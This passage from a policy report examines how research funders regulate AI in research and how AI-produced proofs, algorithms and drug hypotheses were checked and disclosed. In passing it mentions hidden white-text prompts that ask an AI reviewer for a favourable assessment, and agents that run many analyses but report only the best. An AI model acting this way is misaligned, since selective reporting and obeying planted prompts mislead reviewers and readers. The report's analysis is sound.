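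UKRI is considering a larger role for AI. From October 2026 it is introducing eight measures to speed up decisions and respond to generative AI. It aims to cut processing times by at least half by 2031. UKRI plans interviews for higher-risk awards and will test letting its own staff reject weak applications before expert review. It will also use distributed peer review more, in which applicants to a funding round review one another's proposals. Unlike the supply of arXiv moderators, the supply of reviewers then grows with the number of applications.

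Another measure is a trial in which AI assesses past applications and researchers compare its conclusions with the decisions people made. This is a safe way to start, since no applicant's grant depends on it. But agreement with past panels would be weak evidence of good judgement, because human reviewers often disagree with one another. UKRI could also compare the AI's scores with how the funded projects turned out, but that would reveal nothing about good proposals the panels rejected.

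Limits on applicants can be unpopular. When the ERC announced tighter restrictions on reapplying after a rejection on 16 April 2026, many researchers objected. On 29 April it withdrew most of the changes, keeping wider restrictions only for Synergy Grants. In its letter to researchers, the ERC (2026) blamed growing demand and an unchanged budget, and did not mention AI.

### Rules for the research itself

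Since 8 December 2025, NSF's definition of research misconduct has included fabrication, falsification and plagiarism that a person commits with the help of AI-based tools. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) applies the definition to "proposing or performing research" as well as to reviewing and reporting it. A scientist who uses an agent to invent data therefore cannot argue in defence that the software invented it.

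The definition does not specify how much checking a scientist must do, and it probably would not cover an honest mistake like the one made by the doctor with the drug study.

NIH came closer to addressing AI-conducted research in May 2026, in reminders written with ORI. NIH (2026) listed situations that it may treat as misconduct, such as generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained it another way, or presenting nonexistent references as real. One item on the list is using AI agents to generate whole papers or applications that may contain incorrect, misleading or copied information. Researchers commit misconduct if they intentionally, knowingly or recklessly use AI in a way that departs from accepted practice. NIH added that it does not plan to raise concerns about responsible use.

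The examples cover invented data and altered images but not an agent that tries hundreds of analyses and reports the best one. NIH does advise researchers to describe how they used AI in the research and data analysis, so that others can reproduce the work. Following this advice thoroughly would mean mentioning the other analyses, but a scientist might think it was enough to name the tool. ORI is preparing further guidance on AI "throughout the research process", which could settle this.

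The third version of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) appeared in May. The nonbinding guidelines recommend that funders ask applicants whether they made substantial use of AI to prepare the application and, separately, what role AI has in the research they propose or have carried out. "Substantial" use includes interpreting data, identifying gaps in research and developing hypotheses. The second question resembles the "AI-use plan" that researchers proposed in October, though without a set format.

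The Commission also wants applicants to be able to disclose AI use without being put at a disadvantage. It cites research suggesting that readers may give a text a lower score when they know AI helped write it. A funder could collect the declarations separately and keep them from reviewers. That would work for help with writing, but reviewers would need to see any plan to have an agent run the study, because they have to judge whether the plan is sound.

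The European Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research do not mention agents. The Commission's notice about the new version, *Updated guidance on generative AI in research*, called the revision "targeted and technical". One addition concerns hidden prompts, instructions that an AI can read but a person cannot see, such as white text on a white page asking for a favourable assessment. New working groups are considering further updates on evaluating proposals, peer review and declaring AI use, according to *EU COM group on generative AI use in science*, a notice from the publishers' association STM.

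| Funder | Most recent change | Writing applications | Reviewing applications | AI in the research itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | May 2026 | Limited help only; six applications a year per investigator | No generative AI for critiques | Researchers should describe AI use; examples of possible misconduct |
| NSF | December 2025 | Misconduct definition covers AI tools | Misconduct definition covers AI tools | Misconduct definition covers AI tools |
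| UKRI | June 2026 (joint statement); October 2026 (assessment) | Allowed with human involvement; applicants should declare substantive use | Language polishing only | Outside the scope of these policies |
| ERC | March 2026 | Allowed; the applicant is fully responsible | Language polishing and background searches | Outside the scope of these guidelines |
| European Commission (not binding) | May 2026 | Applicants should declare substantial use | AI should not assess scientific content | Applicants should state AI's role; AI cannot be an author |

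### Public money for AI in research

Governments are also paying for more AI-driven research. On 24 November 2025, President Trump ordered a national programme to speed up science with AI (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025). On 17 March 2026, eight days before the editorial, the US Department of Energy called for proposals to apply new AI models to more than 20 national challenges (*Energy Department Announces $293 Million in Funding to Support Genesis Mission*, 2026). The money is for AI in science generally, not only for agents.

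Under the Department of Energy's $293 million Genesis Mission funding, small teams can get $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months and large teams $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to MeriTalk's *DOE Announces $293M in AI Research Funding Under Genesis Mission*. If all the money went to large teams, it would pay for between 19 and 48 of them. The department will hold a second competition in the 2027 fiscal year, according to its *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026).

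The topics and award sizes do not show whether winners must have their AI's results independently checked, though the detailed terms of the call might. This matters because agents are cheap to run. At $1,120 each, the cost of a FARS paper, the smallest award would pay for about 446 papers, and reviewing those at 12 hours each would take more than 5,300 hours. A funder could require each team to reserve part of its budget, for example a fifth, or $100,000 of the smallest award, for tests by people who had not run the agent.

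Some public money does go towards laboratories that can test an AI's ideas, although access to one doesn't oblige anyone to run the tests. NSF has committed $100 million to a network of automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments, and Britain has an £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. Both examples come from Google DeepMind's July article *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which also praises the Genesis Mission for its plan to connect national laboratories with universities and AI companies.

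### Google DeepMind's proposals and the case for going slower

Google DeepMind makes the agents it wants governments to help scientists use, and it based the article on interviews with ten of its own staff. The article's main argument is that agents have made hypotheses easy to produce, while testing them remains slow and expensive. For example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs to treat scarring of the liver. He chose two candidates, and the company's agent, Co-Scientist, chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of the agent's drugs blocked the scarring, while neither of his showed any benefit. Five drugs are too few to compare the agent with the scientist, and results in liver cells may not hold in patients. But the laboratory tests were needed to show which of the five to pursue.

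The company proposes that governments give all scientists access to the best agents, make public data easy for agents to use, invest in laboratories that can test AI-generated ideas, and let peer reviewers use agents.

The proposal on access benefits the company most directly. Under it, researchers would choose their own tools "without excessive approvals or complex procurement", and governments would consider new money to pay for them. The stated reason, that scientists need access to evaluate the agents independently, is a good one. But procurement is also when a university can insist on complete logs or ask where its data will go, so cutting the paperwork could take away some of its bargaining power.

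The proposal on laboratories is more convincing because it is based on Google DeepMind's admission that its products cannot confirm the ideas they generate. The company already offers independent scientists money for experiments and access to Co-Scientist. That will produce useful tests, but public funders should also pay for tests by scientists who do not depend on the company.

Letting reviewers use agents would conflict with current rules at NIH, UKRI and the ERC. The company suggests starting with objective tasks such as finding errors, where AI is likely to be strongest. It also supports "Human-AI Interaction Cards", short records of the prompts and outputs behind a study's main insight.

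Aiken, Batalis and Tananbaum, three researchers with backgrounds in technology policy and open science, ask for "speed bumps" instead in their spring 2026 essay, *Charting a Course for AI in Science*. They want scientists to have time to discuss what AI should do in research before adopting it further. They propose permanent forums, led by scientists, that would bring together universities, government, charities and industry. They also propose more funding to study how well AI performs research tasks. Their precedents include the 1975 Asilomar conference, which influenced the course of biotechnology. They do not mention the editorial.

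The essay draws on a 2025 workshop where participants described problems from their own work. AI-written consent documents for clinical trials had raised doubts about accuracy and accountability, and AI research assistants had been poor at causal reasoning and at showing how they worked. Aiken and colleagues are less clear about what their forums would decide, or what would happen if members disagreed. If no funder or publisher is ready to adopt a forum's conclusions, its members could talk for years while laboratories make their own choices.

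Google DeepMind wants scientists to get the agents soon and evaluate them by using them, while Aiken and colleagues want more of the discussion to happen first. A funder could do some of both by giving agents to a few laboratories, publishing what went wrong and then deciding whether to pay for more. UKRI's trial on old applications follows this approach.

### What universities have done

Universities have to pass funders' rules on to their staff. The University of California, San Francisco's *NOT-OD-25-132 AI and Submission Limits Guidance for NIH Applications* says principal investigators must certify that their applications comply with the NIH rule on AI. The University of Maine's *New NIH Guidance on Use of AI* (2026) encourages researchers to read the May reminders and predicts that more funding agencies will issue their own. Humboldt University of Berlin's *The European Commission has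 updated its Living Guidelines* tells staff about the new version. These three notices are too few to show how universities in general treat AI research agents.

Many universities also have their own AI guidance. The Commission drew on examples from Harvard, ETH Zurich and Aalto University, and took its main principles from the European academies' code of conduct for research integrity, revised in 2023. The code holds researchers accountable for their work "from idea to publication". The academies wrote this before The AI Scientist existed, but it covers every step the system automates.

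The European Commission advises universities to train staff at all career levels, track AI use and, where possible, run AI tools on systems they control. The last recommendation is meant to protect confidential data, but it could also help with misconduct cases. A university that ran its own agents could keep timestamped logs that researchers could not alter, and would not have to ask an AI company for them.

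Funders' rules leave some decisions to universities. NSF's definition of misconduct applies to research that NSF has funded or proposes to fund, so it does not settle whether a university should accept a thesis chapter that an agent mostly produced, or whether a hiring committee should count a paper produced the same way. Many universities already have a suitable test for theses in the oral examination, because examiners can withhold the degree from a student who cannot explain the agent's work.

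## Do rules prompted by mediocre AI papers suit AI that makes real discoveries?

Disclosure, accountability and limits on submissions clearly make sense for a system like The AI Scientist, which wrote dozens of weak papers, one of which passed peer review at a workshop. Within two months of Nature's paper about that system, AI was producing much better work. On 19 May 2026, Nature published papers on Co-Scientist and Robin, two systems that had suggested drugs worth testing. The next day, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. In November, an AI supplied the main ideas for an algorithm that computer scientists had sought for decades.

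The same demands have different effects in these cases, mostly because the results differ in how other people can check them. A reader can check a proof from the text alone, but a paper about a drug reports experiments that its readers did not see.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when $n$ points are placed on a plane. The corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with unit spacing gives 12. Erdős showed that a suitable grid gives slightly more than $n$ pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better and that the maximum is $n^{1+o(1)}$, where $o(1)$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. OpenAI's model disproved the conjecture by constructing ever larger sets of points with at least $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ pairs, where $\varepsilon$ is a fixed number above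 zero.

Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model used more elaborate number systems and made them more complex as the number of points grew. If the number system stays fixed as points are added, a more elaborate one gives essentially the same result as Erdős's grid, so mathematicians had no reason to think the choice of system mattered.

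According to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the kind of number theory it used, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. He and eight other mathematicians then published a shorter and more general version. One of them, Will Sawin, noticed that the argument needed only one prime number where the model had used many.

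Outsiders could not run OpenAI's internal model, but they could check the argument because every step was written out. Victor Wang, another of the nine, writes that checking went smoothly because the whole argument fits into a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one.

Others could also build on the proof at once. The nine mathematicians' version guarantees an exponent only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$ above 1. Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Sawin separately raised the exponent to 1.014114. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes how a system running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro later arrived at the same central construction without internet access.

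### The minimum spanning tree algorithm

Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the cost of each possible link. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is called a minimum spanning tree. If the possible links form a single ring, the company can leave out the most expensive one and build the rest. Finding that link among $m$ links takes $m-1$ comparisons. Larger networks contain many overlapping rings, which makes the problem harder.

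*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026), posted on 23 November, gives a method that makes no random choices and has a running time proportional to $m$. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work.

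Running the program on a million networks could not show that it is always fast enough, because the next network might be an exception. The authors needed a proof, and they checked it themselves. Other researchers were soon using the new method. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Bosagh Zadeh, 2026) reports that a researcher named Eriksson worked out that $944m$ comparisons are always enough for a network with $m$ links. Bosagh Zadeh adapted part of the method and reduced the number to $5.824m$. For a million links, that is fewer than six million comparisons instead of 944 million. He also proved that some networks need more than $1.641m$.

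Bosagh Zadeh could have built on the proof without checking every line of it, but he had to understand the part he adapted well enough to analyse it in detail. The workshop's reviewers did not have to examine The AI Scientist's paper that closely.

### Co-Scientist and Robin

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin each consist of several AI agents that divide the work of forming hypotheses, proposing experiments and interpreting results. Nature Asia's *AI research assistants that may accelerate scientific discovery* (2026) says that Co-Scientist proposed drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Robin suggested treating dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, with a drug that nobody had proposed for it before. It also suggested follow-up experiments to find out how the treatment worked, and these pointed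 to possible new drug targets.

People chose the diseases and did the laboratory work. Co-Scientist's leukaemia treatments showed promise in experiments on cell lines, which are cells that laboratories keep growing for research. Both teams say their treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. A doctor can't tell from either paper whether the drug will help a patient, whereas a correct proof is enough to show a mathematician that a theorem is true.

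Google DeepMind also describes an unusually direct test of a hypothesis from Co-Scientist. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. In 2024, before his team had published its answer, he described the problem to the system. Two days later it gave him five ranked explanations. The first was his team's own hypothesis, that the bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to move between host species. Surprised, he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no.

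The test worked because Penadés's team had already done the experiments. Without them, he would have had five plausible explanations and no way of knowing which was right. The company also chose which case to describe, so this case doesn't show how often the top-ranked idea is correct.

### Failed attempts matter for experiments but not for proofs

If a model fails to prove a theorem 1,000 times and then succeeds, the proof is as good as if it had come on the first try. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, points out that the unit distance result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Those failures are relevant to judging the model, but they don't affect whether Erdős's conjecture is false.

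The number of attempts changes what an experiment's result means. If a laboratory tests enough useless drugs, a few will look effective by chance, as in p-hacking. A paper that described only those few would mislead even if everything in it were accurate. Retesting the apparent successes in fresh cells would eliminate most of the false ones, but it takes time and money that checking a proof usually does not.

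*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar contrast between mathematics, where an AI can often check a candidate solution at negligible cost as soon as it has produced one, and biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. Statistical claims fall in between. Rerunning the code may take seconds, but it shows only that the reported analysis gives the reported number, not how many other analyses the agent tried.

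A Japanese-language MIT Technology Review article, *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026), describes a dispute over such a claim. In September, Anthropic announced that 950 of its agents had worked for 21 hours and discovered a repeating pattern in the DNA around a known enzyme. The company said nobody had described the pattern before and compared it to the one that led to the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Biologists objected that earlier research existed and that the company was exaggerating. One wrote that finding odd genes next to repeated sequences is often the easy part. Checking that the pattern exists would not settle the argument, because the biologists were disputing its novelty and importance.

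Proofs can be hard to check too. In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, complained that the one she was reading mentioned a lot of earlier work without explaining its relevance.

Software can help check correctness. Some of the 372 results came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. The proof has 17.4 million lines of Lean code, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Reading it at one line per second would take over two years of full-time work, so a computer has to check it. People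 still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means, and even then they may not know why the theorem is true.

### The bottleneck moves to testing

A survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK suggests that testing is now holding up many laboratories. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The scientists also reported spending substantial time checking AI output and leaning towards safer questions.

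A backlog of untested ideas can grow even in a laboratory that is doing well. If a team has ten good ideas a month and can test four, it adds six to the backlog each month. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the team adds 16. The team is better off if AI also helps it choose the best four to test, but not if the extra ideas are worse and nobody can tell.

Faster thinking also saves less time overall than it might seem to. Blekhman notes in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* that Co-Scientist and Robin did in hours what would usually take a team weeks or months. But if a project needs three months of reading and analysis and 21 months of experiments, cutting the three months to a day shortens the project by only about an eighth.

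The survey relies on scientists' own estimates, which can be wrong, and most of its researchers work for Google or Google DeepMind. The companies have a reason to report large savings, but less reason to report a growing backlog. The finding about testing also agrees with what Google DeepMind staff said about their agents in July. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that discovery is still constrained by tasks "that AI may not yet be very good at".

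### What disclosure achieves

The minimum spanning tree proof would be just as correct if its three authors had hidden the AI's role. But disclosure mattered for credit, because readers would otherwise have admired them for ideas they did not come up with.

Other theorists have started to give similar accounts. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026), a paper on a related problem, says that Claude Opus 5.5 discovered an initial algorithm and a hardness result. The authors simplified both, wrote the manuscript, checked the results and took full responsibility. *Minimum-Cost $k$-Arborescence Packing in $\tilde O(km+k^4 n)$ Time* (2026) says which of its main ideas came from the author and which from GPT. Each statement is only a few sentences long, and readers learn much more from it than from "AI was used".

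Naming the model does not credit the people whose work it drew on. Wood says that the AI's paper on unit distances did not properly reference a history of closely related ideas. Colleagues usually assume that a person who leaves out such work did not know about it, but the model was in some sense familiar with all of it. The nine experts who read this paper supplied the missing references, but few AI-assisted papers will have so many expert readers.

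Disclosing AI use can also reveal that two results are less independent than they look. Scientific American reports that two teams submitted proofs of the same result on the same day, and both credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. A proof's validity depends only on its steps, so the shared origin weakens neither proof. But if two teams used the same model to analyse a drug trial, they might both accept the same bad analytical choice, and a reader who didn't know about the model could mistake the second paper for an independent replication.

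For Co-Scientist and Robin, the most useful disclosure would be a list of everything the system proposed, what the laboratory tested and what failed. It matters less whether a person or a machine thought of a drug, because the experiment tests it in the same way. But Robin also analysed the data, and the choice of analysis affects what the experiment appears to show.

### Who can answer for a discovery?

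Khanna, Putterman and Song seem to have contributed few of the main ideas, but they can answer for the paper because they worked through the proof. A rule that authors must have come up with a study's central ideas would have excluded them without making the result more reliable. They would still have qualified under a rule that authors must understand and defend the study. Ordinary authorship rules require both a real contribution and accountability, and verifying and simplifying a hard proof is arguably a contribution.

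Nobody can yet defend a 17.4-million-line proof in that sense. A person can answer for the formal statement and for how they ran the checker, and that is enough to trust that the theorem is true. The same assurance would not be enough for a drug trial, because no software can confirm that nurses recorded the doses correctly.

Somebody has to answer for both Robin's analysis and the laboratory work. A biologist who ran the experiments carefully could vouch for the measurements and still be unable to explain why the system excluded some of them. The requirement for a named person to check each analysis therefore matters more here than in the two mathematical cases. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a review published on 4 December, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to take over large-scale exploration and execution while people remain central to critical judgment and accountability.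 People can judge the work and answer for it only if they can see the choices the AI made.

### Do limits on submissions hold up good work?

ArXiv's limit of two new papers a month would not have stopped the minimum spanning tree paper or the disproof, since each was a single paper. But one person would need 15 and a half years to submit OpenAI's 372 results separately. OpenAI put proofs from the release on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so a limit at arXiv could not have kept them from the public.

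One could exempt papers with a complete Lean proof, because checking them takes little human time. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which used two GPT models, already has public Lean files for its main results. But an agent could prove thousands of true and boring theorems, and the checker would accept all of them. Moderators would still need to decide which deserve attention, so a sensible exemption would be limited too.

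A cap is less necessary for laboratory papers, because the experiments already limit how many a team can produce. It would do more to slow papers based on existing datasets, where an agent can run another analysis in seconds. Failed attempts are also easiest to hide in these papers.

### Do stronger models need fewer restrictions or more?

The case for fewer restrictions is that a rule against AI-conducted research excludes little of value if the papers are mediocre but a lot if they are good. Timothy Gowers, another of the nine mathematicians, writes that he would have recommended the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it. A journal that refused such a paper because an AI wrote it would be rejecting a correct answer to an 80-year-old question.

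Requiring people to rework the paper would have done less harm than a ban and brought some benefit, since the nine mathematicians simplified the argument. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, says that people significantly improved a proof that was already valid. The objection that rules do harm is also weaker in medicine than it first appears. Taking two days to write down which drugs failed adds little to years of clinical trials, though banning the system entirely could deprive patients of a treatment.

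The opposing argument is that better models make fewer mistakes, but the mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose an older model makes errors in 20 of 100 analyses and readers catch 15, leaving five. If a newer model makes errors in only six but readers catch just one, five still get through, and the published record is no better. The record improves only if the number of errors falls by a larger factor than the share readers miss grows.

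Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and thinks mathematicians are not prepared enough for this. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, told Google DeepMind's interviewers that one hallucinated claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output. Finding that claim may take an expert, who then has less time for other work. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) makes the same point about the survey, that scientists are spending some of the time they saved on checking outputs.

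How much checking they do is hard to measure. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when a task required more expertise. The other two-thirds did not necessarily go unchecked, since the scientists may have checked those answers outside the chat. The study comes from OpenAI and does not show how many errors they missed.

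Each argument is right about a different kind of work. A Lean checker tests a proof's logic regardless of how fluent the writing is, so a stronger model that submits complete formal proofs gives people more correct results without making errors harder to catch. The argument for lighter rules is strongest for such proofs and weakest for an agent that analyses data and writes up one finding, because GPT-6-Luna's analyses were nearly all technically sound even when it had chosen them for their results. An ordinary written proof falls between the two, and the nine mathematicians' experience suggests that a short one is much safer to rely on than a long one.

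A journal could therefore base its requirements on how a result can be checked instead of how much of it an AI produced. It could ask a mathematician for a Lean file or a readable proof, and a biologist for the raw data and the complete list of tested drugs. The biologist would have more to submit, even if the AI had done far less of the biologist's work than of the mathematician's.
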